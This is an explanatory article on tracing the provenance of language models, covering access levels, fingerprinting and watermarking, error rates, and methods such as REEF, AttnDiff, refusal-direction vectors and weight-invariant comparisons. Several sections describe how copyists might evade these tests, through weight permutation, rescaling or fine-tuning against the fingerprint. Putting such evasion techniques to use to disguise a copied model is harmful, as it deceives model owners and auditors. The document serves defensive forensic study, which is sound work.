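# Tracing the origin of AI models: inside access, output-only tests and the effect of open-weight releases

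## What counts as a derivative and what an investigator can see

The provenance of a language model is the history of how its developer made it: which earlier model the developer started from, if any, and whose outputs it was trained on. Tracing provenance means working out that history from evidence when the developer's account is missing or in doubt. Typically, a company or research group releases a new model and says it trained the model from scratch, starting from random numbers rather than anybody else's model. Outsiders notice that it performs much like an existing model, or has nearly the same number of parameters, and want to know whether the claim is true.

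No authoritative register records which models derive from which. Hugging Face, a widely used site for sharing models, lets an uploader name the base model on a description page called a model card. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, point out that this entry is optional and that no mechanism exists to check it. It can be missing or wrong without any intent to deceive, for example when an uploader forgets to fill it in or a third party re-uploads somebody else's model without its history. A model's origin matters partly because licence conditions can extend to its remote descendants. A company that pays a vendor to adapt a particular model may also want proof that the vendor used that model. Models inherit weaknesses too, since hostile prompts that an attacker has tuned on a pretrained model work better against its descendants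 than prompts tuned on unrelated models.

The suspect model is the model whose origin is in question, and the source model is the model it may have been derived from. Some papers call the source model the "victim model". An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

### From prompt to text

A stored model consists of parameters, also called weights: often billions of numbers that training has adjusted. When a user sends a prompt, software cuts the text into tokens (words or parts of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer combines them with its own weights and hands new vectors to the next layer. These intermediate numbers are the activations, and the vector of activations at a given layer for a given input is a representation of that input. From the last layer's activations the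 model computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, which is a raw score for that token as the next piece of text. The softmax function then converts the logits z into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

If a vocabulary has only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The natural logarithms of these probabilities, called log-probabilities, are −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. A sampling rule picks one token, the software appends it to the text, and the computation runs again for the next token.

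Sampling makes the output depend on chance and on settings that the operator of the service can change without changing the model. One setting is temperature, the number by which the software divides the logits before the softmax. In the example, the top token has a probability of 0.96 at a temperature of 0.3 and 0.62 at 1.2. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey and benchmark of methods for recognising models, used both temperatures to vary the output of models with identical weights. They also varied the system prompt, the standing instruction that an operator places before the user's text.

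An investigator who can read a model's probabilities can supply a fixed text and record the log-probability the model assigns to each token, given the tokens before it. This involves no random sampling, so another investigator can reproduce the values exactly, as Ogawa and colleagues note.

### Derivatives and distilled students

Shao and colleagues count a model as derived from a source if it "inherits a substantial portion of its learned parameters" (weights), and with them its behaviour. This includes both exact copies and altered ones. The usual alterations are fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset, starting from the source's weights), quantisation (storing the weights at lower precision, for instance 8 bits instead of 32), pruning (removing some of the weights) and merging (combining the weights of two or more models). They set no threshold for "substantial". This rarely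 matters for a fine-tuned model, because all its inherited weights started at the source's values. Merged models are harder to handle because they have several parents, so Ogawa and colleagues leave them out of their family trees.

A distilled student model inherits behaviour from a teacher model. Its developer trains it to reproduce outputs collected from the teacher, and its starting weights can come from anywhere. For example, in *Poster*, Chen and Du (2026) used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, from Alibaba's Qwen family, to teach students that all began as Llama-3.2-3B, a smaller model from Meta. Each student is therefore a derivative of Llama and has none of Qwen's weights, only what it learned from Qwen's written-out reasoning.

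Inherited weights and inherited behaviour leave different evidence. Shao and colleagues explain that direct weight comparison works because the space of possible weights is so large that models trained independently end up with very different weights. A close match is therefore hard to explain except by copying. Distillation into a student with different starting weights produces no such match, and *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes weight comparison as typically weak against distillation.

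Chen and Du instead looked for evidence of the teacher in the student's probabilities. They fine-tuned 50 models on the teacher's reasoning and 50 on reference answers to questions from the same pool, then measured how much probability each model gave to the teacher's text. The two groups' scores over 500 questions did not overlap. The conditions favoured the auditor, who drew the test questions from the students' own training material and trained the comparison models with the same procedure as the suspects. Outside such an experiment, models can behave alike for innocent reasons. Liu and colleagues raise this problem for tests of what data a model has seen, since a model that learned from a similar dataset can give similar responses.

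A model can inherit weights from one model and also be trained on the outputs of another. Shao and colleagues list DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B among the descendants of Qwen2.5-14B because its developer, the Chinese company DeepSeek, started with Qwen's weights and trained them on the outputs of its own model R1. Comparing weights can reveal the Qwen ancestry but not the training on R1's outputs. An investigator therefore can't tell from the word "distilled" in a model's name or description whether the model also inherited weights, or from which model.

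### Three levels of access

An investigator's access shapes an inquiry more than the investigator's identity does. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) bases its whole classification on access because the same party may have different access in different cases. In tracing a model's origin, the level of access means access to the suspect model. Methods commonly assume that the investigator already has the full source model, either as its owner or because it is open-weight.

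An investigator with white-box access has the suspect model's weights, and so can run the model on any input and read the activations, logits and probabilities it computes before producing text. Shao and colleagues sort white-box methods into those that use the stored weights, those that use the activations as an input passes through the model, and those that use gradients, which measure how a small change in each weight would change the model's error.

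With black-box access, the investigator sees only the text that the suspect returns. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) lists the weights, logits, token probabilities, activations, system prompt and sampling settings as hidden from the investigator. Two services that run the same weights under different instructions can therefore look different to the investigator.

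Grey-box access lies between the two, and authors use the term in two ways. Most recent papers on tracing models mean log-probabilities without activations. Ogawa and colleagues define it so and expressly exclude intermediate representations; Chen and Du, and *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025), likewise mean token probabilities. Work on auditing AI systems tends to draw the line more widely. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) includes activations as well as sampling probabilities, and allows for "many corresponding shades of grey". Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, follow that usage: an evaluator who can observe activations has grey-box access, and one who can also change them has white-box access. (*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*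 departs from both and applies the term to the logs, prompts and tool records of a deployed system, with no view into the model.)

Authors who recognise only two levels of access must class the middle cases as either white-box or black-box. *AdaptPrint* (2026) treats activations as white-box information, while *Ghost in the Transformer* (2025) classes methods that read logits or top probabilities as black-box, as do Shao and colleagues. A method labelled "black-box" may therefore need logits or probabilities that a text-only service never returns.

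From here on, grey-box access means that the investigator sees some internal information about the suspect model but does not have its weights. That information is log-probabilities unless activations are specified. Black-box access means that the investigator sees only the model's text output.

An investigator who sees only text can estimate probabilities by sending more requests. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* obtains the same signal directly where the service returns probabilities and by repeated sampling where it returns only text. For the top token in the earlier example, which has a probability of 0.67, 100 requests give an estimate with a standard error of about 0.05. A token with a probability of one in ten thousand would appear on average once in ten thousand requests, whereas an interface that reports the log-probability of any supplied token gives the figure at once.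 According to Kim and Lee in *What Can Passive API Access Verify About Model Provenance?*, even one log-probability per returned token is enough to screen suspects, though not for definitive attribution. Charnock and colleagues warn that outsiders can analyse log-probabilities to work out a model's size and details of its architecture, which gives companies a reason to withhold them.

### Fingerprints, watermarks and error rates

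A fingerprint is a feature of a model that nobody planted. It has to survive the changes a copyist might make and differ between unrelated models, even when they share an architecture. Suppose an investigator measures how widely the weights are spread in each of a model's 32 layers. If the suspect's 32 numbers correlate with the source's at 0.99, and the correlation for unrelated models never exceeds 0.4, the sequence can serve as a fingerprint.

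A watermark is a signal that the developer plants in advance, in the model or in its outputs. For example, a developer might train a model to answer ten nonsense prompts with ten arbitrary words. If a suspect model gives the expected word for nine of the prompts, this is very unlikely to be chance. Nobody can add a watermark to copies of a model already in circulation, and planting one may make the model perform slightly worse. Some researchers call these prompts and answers "instructional fingerprinting", but Shao and colleagues and Liu and colleagues classify them as watermarks because someone planted them.

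A test for either kind of evidence usually yields a score, and the investigator must choose a threshold above which to call two models related. The false positive rate is the share of unrelated models that score above the threshold, so 2 out of 100 is a rate of 0.02. When derivatives are rare, even a low rate can make many of the positive results wrong. Among 1,000 models of which 10 are derivatives, a test with a false positive rate of 0.01 wrongly flags about 10 unrelated models, so even if it catches every derivative, about half the models it flags are unrelated. Measuring a very low rate also takes many unrelated models. Chen and Du had 50 for comparison, so their estimate could change only in steps of 0.02, which is too coarse to establish a rate of one in a thousand.

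AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes how well a test performs across all possible thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen derivative scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated model, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If two derivatives score 0.9 and 0.6 and two unrelated models score 0.7 and 0.2, the derivative scores higher in three of the four possible pairs and the AUC is 0.75. On LeaFBench, a benchmark built by Shao and colleagues, the best weight comparisons had AUCs above 0.99, while every output-only test had an AUC below 0.72.

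A test with a middling AUC can be useless for accusations. When Chen and Du judged models by one question at a time, the log-probability signal had an AUC of 0.672 but caught under 9 per cent of the distilled cases at a false positive rate of 5 per cent. The same signal reached an AUC of 1.000 when they combined the evidence from all the questions into one score per model.

### What publication gives and costs

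Publishing a model's weights gives every outsider white-box access. Anyone can download a suspect model and compare it with possible sources without the developer's cooperation, and *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) addresses this kind of offline audit. But the publisher of a source model also gives up control over copies. Anyone with the weights can fine-tune, prune, quantise or reorder them on private machines, where the publisher can't see it. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) notes that such changes can preserve most of a model's abilities while hiding its origin. If the copyist then sells access to the altered model but keeps its weights private, the original publisher may have only its text output to examine.

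## REEF: comparing the internal representations of two models

Fine-tuning can change how a model writes while leaving much of its internal organisation in place. REEF (Representation Encoding Fingerprints) tests for that inherited organisation. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) presented it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, after circulating a preprint in October 2024. They wanted a fingerprint that works on models already in circulation, even after changes large enough to make a comparison of weights fail. The test requires no training and alters neither model.

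The investigator has to run both models and read the activations at one layer. White-box access allows this, as would grey-box access that includes activations, because the calculation doesn't use the weights directly.

### From 200 prompts to one score

Zhang and colleagues used 200 items from TruthfulQA, a collection of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. The investigator feeds the same items to both models in the same order and records the activations at one layer. Each model's activations form a table with one row per prompt and one column per dimension of the representation. Most of the published scores come from layer 18; Llama-2-7B, the paper's usual source model, has 32 layers. Its table has 200 rows and 4,096 columns.

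REEF compares how each model relates the prompts to one another, because the columns of two such tables cannot be compared directly. Training gives no fixed meaning to the seventh dimension, so the seventh column in one model has no counterpart in an independently trained one. The number of columns can also differ. A version of Llama-2-7B pruned to 1.3 billion parameters, for example, has only 2,048.

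The investigator first centres each column by subtracting its average over the 200 prompts. The investigator then computes the dot product of every pair of rows by multiplying the two vectors dimension by dimension and adding up the results. The dot product is large and positive when two prompts produce similar vectors and negative when they produce opposed ones. These dot products form a 200-by-200 table, called a Gram matrix, whose size does not depend on the number of dimensions.

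The last step measures how closely the two Gram matrices agree. Write X for the suspect's activations, Y for the source's and m for the number of prompts. The Gram matrices before centring are K_X = XXᵀ and K_Y = YYᵀ, and the matrix H = I − (1/m)11ᵀ does the centring. The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) is then

HSIC(X, Y) = tr(K_X H K_Y H) / (m − 1)²

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. In this case it equals what one gets by multiplying the two centred Gram matrices entry by entry and adding everything up. Dividing by each model's HSIC with itself puts the result on a scale from 0 to 1:

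CKA(X, Y) = HSIC(X, Y) / √(HSIC(X, X) · HSIC(Y, Y))

The REEF score is linear centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Simon Kornblith and colleagues proposed in 2019 as a general way to compare neural networks. Zhang and colleagues also tried a non-linear version, found similar results and kept the linear one because it is quicker to compute.

Suppose the source model's activations for three prompts, in a single dimension, are 5, 4 and 3. Their average is 4, so the centred values are (1, 0, −1), and the Gram matrix has the rows (1, 0, −1), (0, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 1). Multiplying this matrix by itself entry by entry and adding up the results gives 4. Dividing by (3 − 1)² = 4 gives an HSIC of 1, and the source scores 1 against itself.

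A suspect with centred activations (1, −1, 0) has a Gram matrix with the rows (1, −1, 0), (−1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0). Only the top left entry is non-zero in both matrices, so the products add up to 1 and the HSIC is 0.25. The suspect's HSIC with itself is 1, which makes the score 0.25.

Another suspect has centred activations (1, −2, 1). Its Gram matrix has a 1 in each corner, while the source's has 1, −1, −1 and 1. The products of these entries cancel, so the score is 0. The source has different activations for the first and third prompts, while this suspect has the same activation for both and a different one for the second.

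With so few prompts, unrelated models can easily agree by chance. Zhang and colleagues varied the number from 10 to 1,000 and found that most models' scores settled after 200 to 300. Scores for derivatives of Llama-2-7B stayed close to 1 throughout, while those for unrelated models fell below 0.2 as the researchers added prompts. The gap between derivatives and unrelated models also depended on which prompts were used. It was about 0.8 on TruthfulQA and about 0.5 on ToxiGen, a collection of hateful and harmless statements. A threshold set on one collection of prompts therefore can't simply be applied to another.

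### Changes that leave the score alone

Someone who wants to hide a copied model can reorder the dimensions of its representations and rearrange the weights to match, without changing the model's output. This doesn't affect CKA, which is computed from dot products, because a dot product is a sum and the order of its terms doesn't matter. If two prompts give the vectors (1, 2) and (3, 4), the dot product is 1·3 + 2·4 = 11. After swapping the dimensions, it is 2·4 + 1·3, which is also 11.

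Reordering the dimensions means multiplying X by a permutation matrix P, for which PPᵀ = I. The Gram matrix stays the same, since (XP)(XP)ᵀ = XPPᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ. Rotations, which mix the dimensions while preserving lengths and angles, also leave it unchanged because their matrices satisfy the same condition.

Multiplying all of a model's activations by the same positive number leaves its CKA score unchanged, but scaling each dimension by a different factor can change it. Zhang and colleagues' theorem refers to "column-wise scaling", but its formula covers only the first case, multiplying the whole table by one positive number c. This multiplies the Gram matrix by c², along with the numerator and denominator of the CKA fraction, so the c² cancels. For an example of the second case, suppose a source has two dimensions, with centred activations (1, 0, −1) and (1, −2, 1) over three prompts, and someone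 copies the model and shrinks the second dimension to a tenth of its size. The CKA between source and copy falls from 1 to 0.34.

Zhang and colleagues reordered the dimensions of Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-1.5-7B, and separately multiplied everything by 0.8. REEF gave a similarity score of 1.0000 in all six cases. A direct comparison of weights gave 0 for all three reordered models, because it matches weights by position and was run without first undoing the reordering.

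### Why fine-tuning leaves the pattern in place and text hides it

Pretraining builds a model's representations over a very large amount of text, two trillion tokens for Llama-2. Fine-tuning then adjusts the weights wherever that reduces the error on the new data. If pretraining has already produced vectors that separate questions about medicine from questions about law, further training on medical questions can build on that separation, and replacing it would not in itself reduce the error. A model trained independently can end up with a different arrangement. This is an explanation of what researchers observe, but nobody has derived from it how much fine-tuning a fingerprint will survive.

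Zhang and colleagues first checked the idea with a simpler tool than CKA. They paired TruthfulQA questions with true and false answers and trained a linear classifier on Llama-2-7B's layer-18 activations to distinguish the true answers from the false ones. The classifier was right on 80 per cent of held-out items. Without retraining, its accuracy was 74 to 76 per cent on four fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B, but 45 to 51 per cent on Mistral, Baichuan, Qwen and InternLM models, which is about chance.

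The experiment shows that fine-tuned models keep their source's coordinates, but it can't show that the unrelated models arrange the prompts differently, because the classifier would also fail on a copy of the source model with its dimensions reordered. The classifier also can't be applied to a pruned model with fewer dimensions. REEF uses CKA because it avoids both problems.

Little of this structure shows in the text, which contains only the token picked at each step. Two unrelated models can both answer "Canberra" after quite different computations. And if a developer fine-tunes a model to write in another language or give much shorter answers, its text may share hardly any words with the source model's, even though the representations of the prompts still relate to one another in nearly the same way in both models. Zhang and colleagues therefore limit the method to models whose representations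 can be inspected.

### The first results

In 2024 Zhang and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B with six of its derivatives and six unrelated models of similar size. The derivatives included a 4-bit quantised copy, Meta's chat version and Code Llama, which Meta had trained further on code. The derivatives averaged a score of 0.9585 and the unrelated models 0.2361. At layer 18 alone, the averages were 0.9973 and 0.2223.

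Extensive further training was the more demanding test. The table below compares REEF with two methods that compare weights. PCS joins all of each model's weights into one long vector and measures the angle between the two models' vectors. ICS does the same with combinations of weights from the last two layers, chosen because they stay the same when the weights are rearranged in certain ways.

| Derivative of Llama-2-7B | Further training (tokens) | REEF | ICS | PCS |
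|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-finance-7B | 5 million | 0.9950 | 0.9952 | 0.9979 |
| Vicuna-1.5-7B | 370 million | 0.9985 | 0.9949 | 0.9985 |
| WizardMath-7B | 1.8 billion | 0.9979 | 0.9994 | 0.0250 |
| Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B | 13 billion | 0.9974 | 0.4996 | 0.0127 |
| Code Llama 7B | 500 billion | 0.9947 | 0.2550 | 0.0105 |
| Llemma-7B | 700 billion | 0.9962 | 0.2257 | 0.0098 |

Llemma's further training was about a third as long as Llama-2's pretraining, but its REEF score hardly changed. It is less certain how badly the weight comparisons failed. *ATTNDIFF* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) repeats the REEF scores but reports different weight scores for Llemma, 0.5104 on ICS and 0.5052 on PCS. In both papers, the two weight scores fall steeply under heavy training while REEF's stays near 1.

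Results for pruned models were similar. Versions of Llama-2-7B cut down to 1.3 or 2.7 billion parameters scored between 0.9278 and 0.9991 on REEF, against 0.35 to 0.61 on ICS. Zhang and colleagues also report that REEF still recognised models after they had removed up to 90 per cent of the parameters without retraining. Those models predicted text very poorly, so this result is little evidence of how well REEF would recognise copies anyone would want to use.

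Merged models were harder. EvoLLM-JP-7B is a weighted average of three models with the same architecture, and REEF scored it between 0.9374 and 0.9635 against its three parents. FuseLLM-7B combines the output probabilities of three models with different origins: Llama-2-7B, OpenLLaMA-7B and MPT-7B. It scored 0.9996 against Llama-2 but only 0.6713 and 0.6200 against the other two. PCS gave 0.9997 for Llama-2 and almost 0 for the others, so FuseLLM's weights evidently came from Llama-2, and OpenLLaMA and MPT acted more like teachers in distillation. (For another merged model, FuseChat-7B, the published table prints the same three REEF scores, digit for digit, as for the pruned 2.7-billion-parameter models. That looks like a copying error, and the figures support no conclusion about FuseChat.)

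Zhang and colleagues count the scores of 0.67 and 0.62 as successful identifications, but another of their experiments makes that doubtful. They trained a small model from scratch on the 57-billion-token dataset behind an existing model, 1.5-Pints, with the data in a different order and with different training settings. A derivative of their model scored 0.988 to 0.998 against its true source, depending on the layer, and 0.76 to 0.79 against the original 1.5-Pints, which shared its data but none of its weights. The true source still stood out clearly. But an innocent developer's model trained on the same dataset would have scored higher than the two suspected sources of FuseLLM did, so a score in the 0.6s or 0.7s isn't enough on its own to prove an accusation.

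### An attempt to evade the test

A copyist who knows about REEF might fine-tune a stolen model with a second goal besides the task: to make its representations unlike the source's. Zhang and colleagues tried this with OPT-1.3B, an older and smaller open-weight model from Meta. They used LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed, and they minimised a combined loss:

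L = L_task + λ · L_custom

L_task measured the error on a text-generation dataset, L_custom penalised similarity between the original and the fine-tuned model, and λ set the balance between the two. None of the values of λ tested reduced the similarity of the representations. Training on L_custom alone did move the representations apart, but it ruined the model, which might then answer any prompt with "and and and and".

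Zhang and colleagues conclude that a copyist can't escape REEF in this way, because a model's abilities depend on the same representations that the attack has to change. Their attack failed, but it was too weak and too narrowly tested to support that conclusion. Their custom loss compared the models' logits, whereas REEF compares activations at a middle layer. A copyist could aim the loss at that layer, train all the weights and use far more computing power. The experiment also used only one small model and one dataset.

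### Finding the parent among close relatives

*Beyond QA Matching* (Zeng, Chen and Wu, 2026) independently re-ran REEF in September 2026 on a harder task. It assembled 34 open-weight models, 22 of which had a publicly documented direct parent. For each of the 22, REEF had to rank up to 19 candidate parents, including siblings and more distant ancestors. For a quantised copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, it had to rank the Instruct model above the base model that Instruct came from.

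REEF ranked the documented parent first in 15 of the 22 cases and among the top three in 21. Its AUC for telling direct parents from models of other families was 0.968. So it nearly always identified the right family but often failed to pick out the parent within it. When every member of a family scores close to 1, small differences decide the order. These results fit the claims of Zhang and colleagues, who describe REEF as a way to find a model's root origin and leave the tracing of several generations to future work.

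The formula also gives the same value whichever model comes first, CKA(X, Y) = CKA(Y, X). A high score can't show which of two models is the parent, or whether both descend from a third. An investigator needs release dates, training records or other outside evidence to establish that.

Tests that use only text did worse than REEF overall in the re-run. LLMmap, which compares answers to eight fixed questions, ranked the parent first in 5 of the 22 cases, and ZeroPrint did so in 7. Model Equality Testing, which compares 250 sampled completions per model, did so in 14, one fewer than REEF, but fell well behind REEF on the coarser question, with an AUC of 0.779. Zeng and colleagues ran the comparison to introduce their own method, which uses the probabilities of four answer letters and ranked the parent first in all 22 cases. They therefore had an interest in REEF doing worse than their method,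 but they describe the procedure in enough detail for others to repeat it.

Before computing CKA, Zeng and colleagues divided each dimension by its standard deviation over the prompts, which affects how to read their scores. They call this the usual REEF preprocessing, but the formula in the REEF paper has no such step. The division cancels any separate scale factor that a copyist may have applied to a dimension, and so closes the gap in the theorem. It also removes the invariance to rotation, because a rotation mixes the dimensions and changes their standard deviations. With this step, Qwen2.5-7B and its Instruct version scored 0.816, far below the 0.99 typical of Llama-2's derivatives in the REEF paper and not much above the 0.76 to 0.79 of the two models that shared only their training data. The procedures differ, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but they are a reason not to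 apply one paper's threshold to another's scores.

### Attention as the fingerprint

AttnDiff applies CKA to a different internal signal, the model's attention. Each layer of a language model contains attention heads, which set how much each token draws on the tokens before it. For every token, a head produces a list of weights that add up to 1. Zhang, Xu and colleagues noticed that when they changed a single word to reverse a sentence's meaning, attention shifted in similar ways in related models.

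Their test uses 60 pairs of prompts, ten from each of six fields such as medicine, mathematics and program code. One pair consists of the statements that parallel lines never intersect and that they always intersect. For each pair, the investigator records every head's attention weights on both prompts and subtracts one prompt's weights from the other's. This gives one matrix per head, and the investigator keeps its three largest singular values, which measure the strength of its main patterns. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads yields 3,072 numbers per pair. The investigator then uses CKA to compare the two models' tables of these numbers over the 60 pairs, just as REEF uses it over 200 prompts. The procedure takes about five minutes for a 7-billion-parameter model on one graphics card.

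The subtraction matters a good deal. When Zhang, Xu and colleagues used plain attention weights, Code Llama scored 0.51 against Llama-2 and Llemma scored 0.29. When they used differences instead, both models scored about 0.99.

AttnDiff had an AUC of 0.9883 and REEF 0.9867 in a test on 36 derivatives of Llama-2-7B and 33 unrelated models. The difference amounts to about two of the 1,188 possible pairs of a derivative and an unrelated model, so on this evidence neither method is better at ranking derivatives above unrelated models.

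In the same experiment, REEF with a cut-off of 0.5 wrongly flagged none of the 33 unrelated models but missed 8 of the 36 derivatives. Lowering the cut-off to 0.1 caught all 36 derivatives but also flagged 19 unrelated models. The 2024 averages had suggested a much clearer separation. Zhang, Xu and colleagues included models that had gone through preference optimisation (training on judgements of which answer is better), and report that representations can drift under such training. AttnDiff also had false alarms. Its abstract contrasts scores above 0.98 for derivatives with scores below 0.22 for unrelated models, yet the reported precision at a cut-off of 0.25 implies that about 8 of the 33 unrelated models scored above that cut-off.

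Zhang, Xu and colleagues also tested a copyist who has seen some of the prompts. Using two related models from Google's Gemma-2 family, they briefly trained the suspect model to suppress the attention differences. When the copyist knew 12 of the 60 pairs, the CKA on those 12 fell from 0.992 to 0.738, but it stayed at 0.967 on the unseen pairs and at 0.991 on a fresh set. The attacked model became slightly better at predicting ordinary text, whereas evasion had badly damaged the model in the OPT experiment. The attack was tested on only one pair of models, with little training. Even so, investigators have reason to keep their prompts private and replace any that leak, and the 200 TruthfulQA items that REEF uses are public.

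### Refusal directions

Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, and this leaves a trace in its activations. Xu and Sheng (2026), in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, use that trace as a fingerprint. They run a model on about 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless prompts and record the activations at the last token of each. At every layer ℓ they average the vectors in each group and take the normalised difference:

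r_ℓ = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / ‖μ_harmful − μ_harmless‖

The unit vector r_ℓ points from the average representation of harmless prompts at layer ℓ towards the average representation of harmful ones. The investigator averages r_ℓ over the middle 90 per cent of the layers and rescales the result to length 1 to get one vector per model. The investigator then compares two models by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

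Xu and Sheng matched all 76 derivatives in their main test to the correct one of six families. Similarity depended on how the developer had modified the model. Across seven base models, quantised copies scored 0.966 or higher against their source, fine-tuned ones 0.68 to 0.93 and merged ones 0.67 to 0.79. Two Llama models with their refusal behaviour removed still scored 0.47 and 0.50. A pruned Llama-3.1-8B kept much less of the fingerprint, scoring only about 0.3 against other derivatives of the same base.

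Independently trained models scored between −0.02 and 0.03. Geometry alone would produce scores this close to zero, because independently trained models have no shared order of dimensions, and two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. The low scores therefore don't show that the models refuse in different ways, although Xu and Sheng take them as proof that each family's fingerprint is unique. A copyist who reordered a stolen model's dimensions should also be able to push its score towards zero, because the cosine, unlike CKA, depends on matching the dimensions one by one. Xu and Sheng did not test targeted attacks, which they name as an open problem. They also stress that the method requires white-box access, so it suits audits in which a developer hands over the model.

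Their comparison of methods helps to explain the results of the 2026 re-run. They report that REEF, the refusal vectors and a weight-based method each found the right family for all 48 derivatives. REEF's figure deserves less trust than the other two because the text doesn't describe how they ran it. Naming one family out of six is much easier than picking a direct parent from a list full of its siblings.

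### Models that also process images

Multimodal models, which accept images as well as text, expose a limit that better thresholds won't remove. A developer typically builds one from a vision encoder that turns an image into vectors, an existing language model, and a connector that translates between the two. Training the large parts from scratch is expensive, so many developers reuse the same ones. For instance, Qwen2-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-Qwen2-7B come from different developers but both use the language model Qwen2.

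*Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (Huang, Tong and Chen, 2026) found that white-box fingerprints designed for text models, including REEF, identify multimodal models poorly. The fingerprints detect the underlying language model but miss what each developer added to it. Two products built on Qwen2 can therefore look like source and copy even though neither developer took anything from the other. The test correctly detects their common descent, but an investigator who wants to know whether one company copied another's finished multimodal model needs evidence from the parts that the two products don't share.

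Huang and colleagues look for signs of a model's origin in the attention from text tokens to image tokens, because this depends on how each developer trained the language model to use images. Their method, AttnPrint, treats the attention weights as a signal, keeps only the slow variations, which fine-tuning and merging disturb least, and reduces each layer to a single number. They tested their methods on 154 models from 19 architectures and report that AttnPrint identified derivatives after five kinds of modification. Like REEF, AttnPrint works only if the investigator has access to the suspect model's internals.

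## AWM: comparing weights that may have been disguised

Investigators can compare the published weights of two models without writing prompts or running the models, but a developer can disguise a derivative by rearranging its weights before release. In *HuRef*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2023) treated a model's weights as one long vector and found that once pretraining has converged, the vector's direction hardly changes, even after continued pretraining, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning from human feedback. If two models' vectors point the same way, investigators can infer a common base. However, rearranging the weights can change this direction without changing anything the model does.

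### Different weights, same outputs

A simple example is a network with one input and two neurons. Each neuron multiplies the input by its incoming weight and outputs the result, or 0 if the result is negative. The network then multiplies each neuron's output by that neuron's outgoing weight and adds the two products.

Suppose the first neuron has an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 2, and the second has −1 and 1. For an input of 3, the neurons produce 6 and 0, so the output is 2·6 + 1·0 = 12. For an input of −3, they produce 0 and 3, so the output is 3.

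Now a copyist swaps the two neurons, keeping each one's weights with it. The outputs are still 12 and 3, because the order of addition doesn't matter. With the incoming weights listed first, the source's weights are (2, −1, 2, 1) and the copy's are (−1, 2, 1, 2). The dot product is −2 − 2 + 2 + 2 = 0, so an exact copy has a cosine similarity of 0 with its source.

Ten neurons can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, and a layer of a language model has thousands of neurons. Shuffling a layer at random leaves, on average, one neuron in its original position. Comparing the weights position by position then pairs almost every weight with an unrelated one, and the cosine similarity falls close to 0.

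Nearly all language models are transformers, an architecture that allows several such rearrangements but also restricts them. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AWM*, worked out which ones leave the model's attention unchanged. Each layer adds its result to the vector it received, so a copyist who reorders the dimensions has to do so the same way throughout the model. The model also rescales the vectors to a standard size and multiplies each dimension by its own learned factor. Reordering the dimensions, flipping the signs of some and multiplying all of them by one constant can pass through this step. A rotation that mixes dimensions "generally" can't, according to the paper, so there may be exceptions.

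A copyist has more freedom to disguise the attention weights. The model uses a query matrix and a key matrix to compute a query and a key for each token, and one token's attention to another depends on the dot product of the first token's query and the second's key. Rotating both vectors by the same angle preserves that product. For example, (1, 2) and (3, 4) have a dot product of 11, and a quarter turn changes them to (−2, 1) and (−4, 3), which also have a dot product of 11. Many models also mark a token's position by rotating its query and key, so a disguise has to be compatible with those rotations.

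### Combinations that cancel the disguise

HuRef compares combinations of weights that the rearrangement doesn't change. In the two-neuron network, multiplying each neuron's incoming weight by its outgoing weight and adding the results gives 2·2 + (−1)·1 = 3 for the source and (−1)·1 + 2·2 = 3 for the copy. HuRef uses three such "invariant terms" for transformers.

It also offers a way to compare models whose owners won't publish their weights. The owner computes the invariant terms privately, converts them into a picture and publishes it. A cryptographic technique called a zero-knowledge proof lets outsiders check, without seeing the weights, that the owner made the picture honestly. The suspected model's owner has to cooperate, which limits the method's use in a dispute.

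The REEF paper reports that HuRef's score (ICS in the earlier table) fell almost to 0 in the reordering test described earlier, which appears to contradict HuRef's claim of invariance. But a score based on the models' logits also collapsed in that test, and a proper disguise leaves the logits unchanged. The reordering therefore seems to have changed what the models computed, and HuRef was not built to withstand that kind of change.

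GhostSpec, the method introduced in *Ghost in the Transformer*, uses singular values. A two-by-two matrix turns a circle of radius 1 into an ellipse, and the matrix's singular values are the lengths of the ellipse's two half-axes. Rotating the ellipse doesn't change these lengths. For each layer, GhostSpec multiplies the query matrix by the key matrix, and the value matrix by the output matrix (these last two determine what information attention passes on). It then compares the larger singular values of the products, because fine-tuning mostly affects the small ones. If the models have different numbers of layers, an alignment algorithm pairs the layers and penalizes skipped ones.

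This worked on disguised copies. A rearranged copy of Llama-2-7B and a rescaled one each scored 0.9761 against the original, while direct weight comparison gave only 0.3863 and 0.5970, respectively. Over 55 pairs of models, GhostSpec reached an F1 score of 0.9867, against 0.9610 for REEF. F1 combines the share of accusations that are correct with the share of derivatives caught, and 1 is perfect. The F1 scores are inflated for every method because the researchers chose each threshold to give the best F1 on the same 55 pairs.

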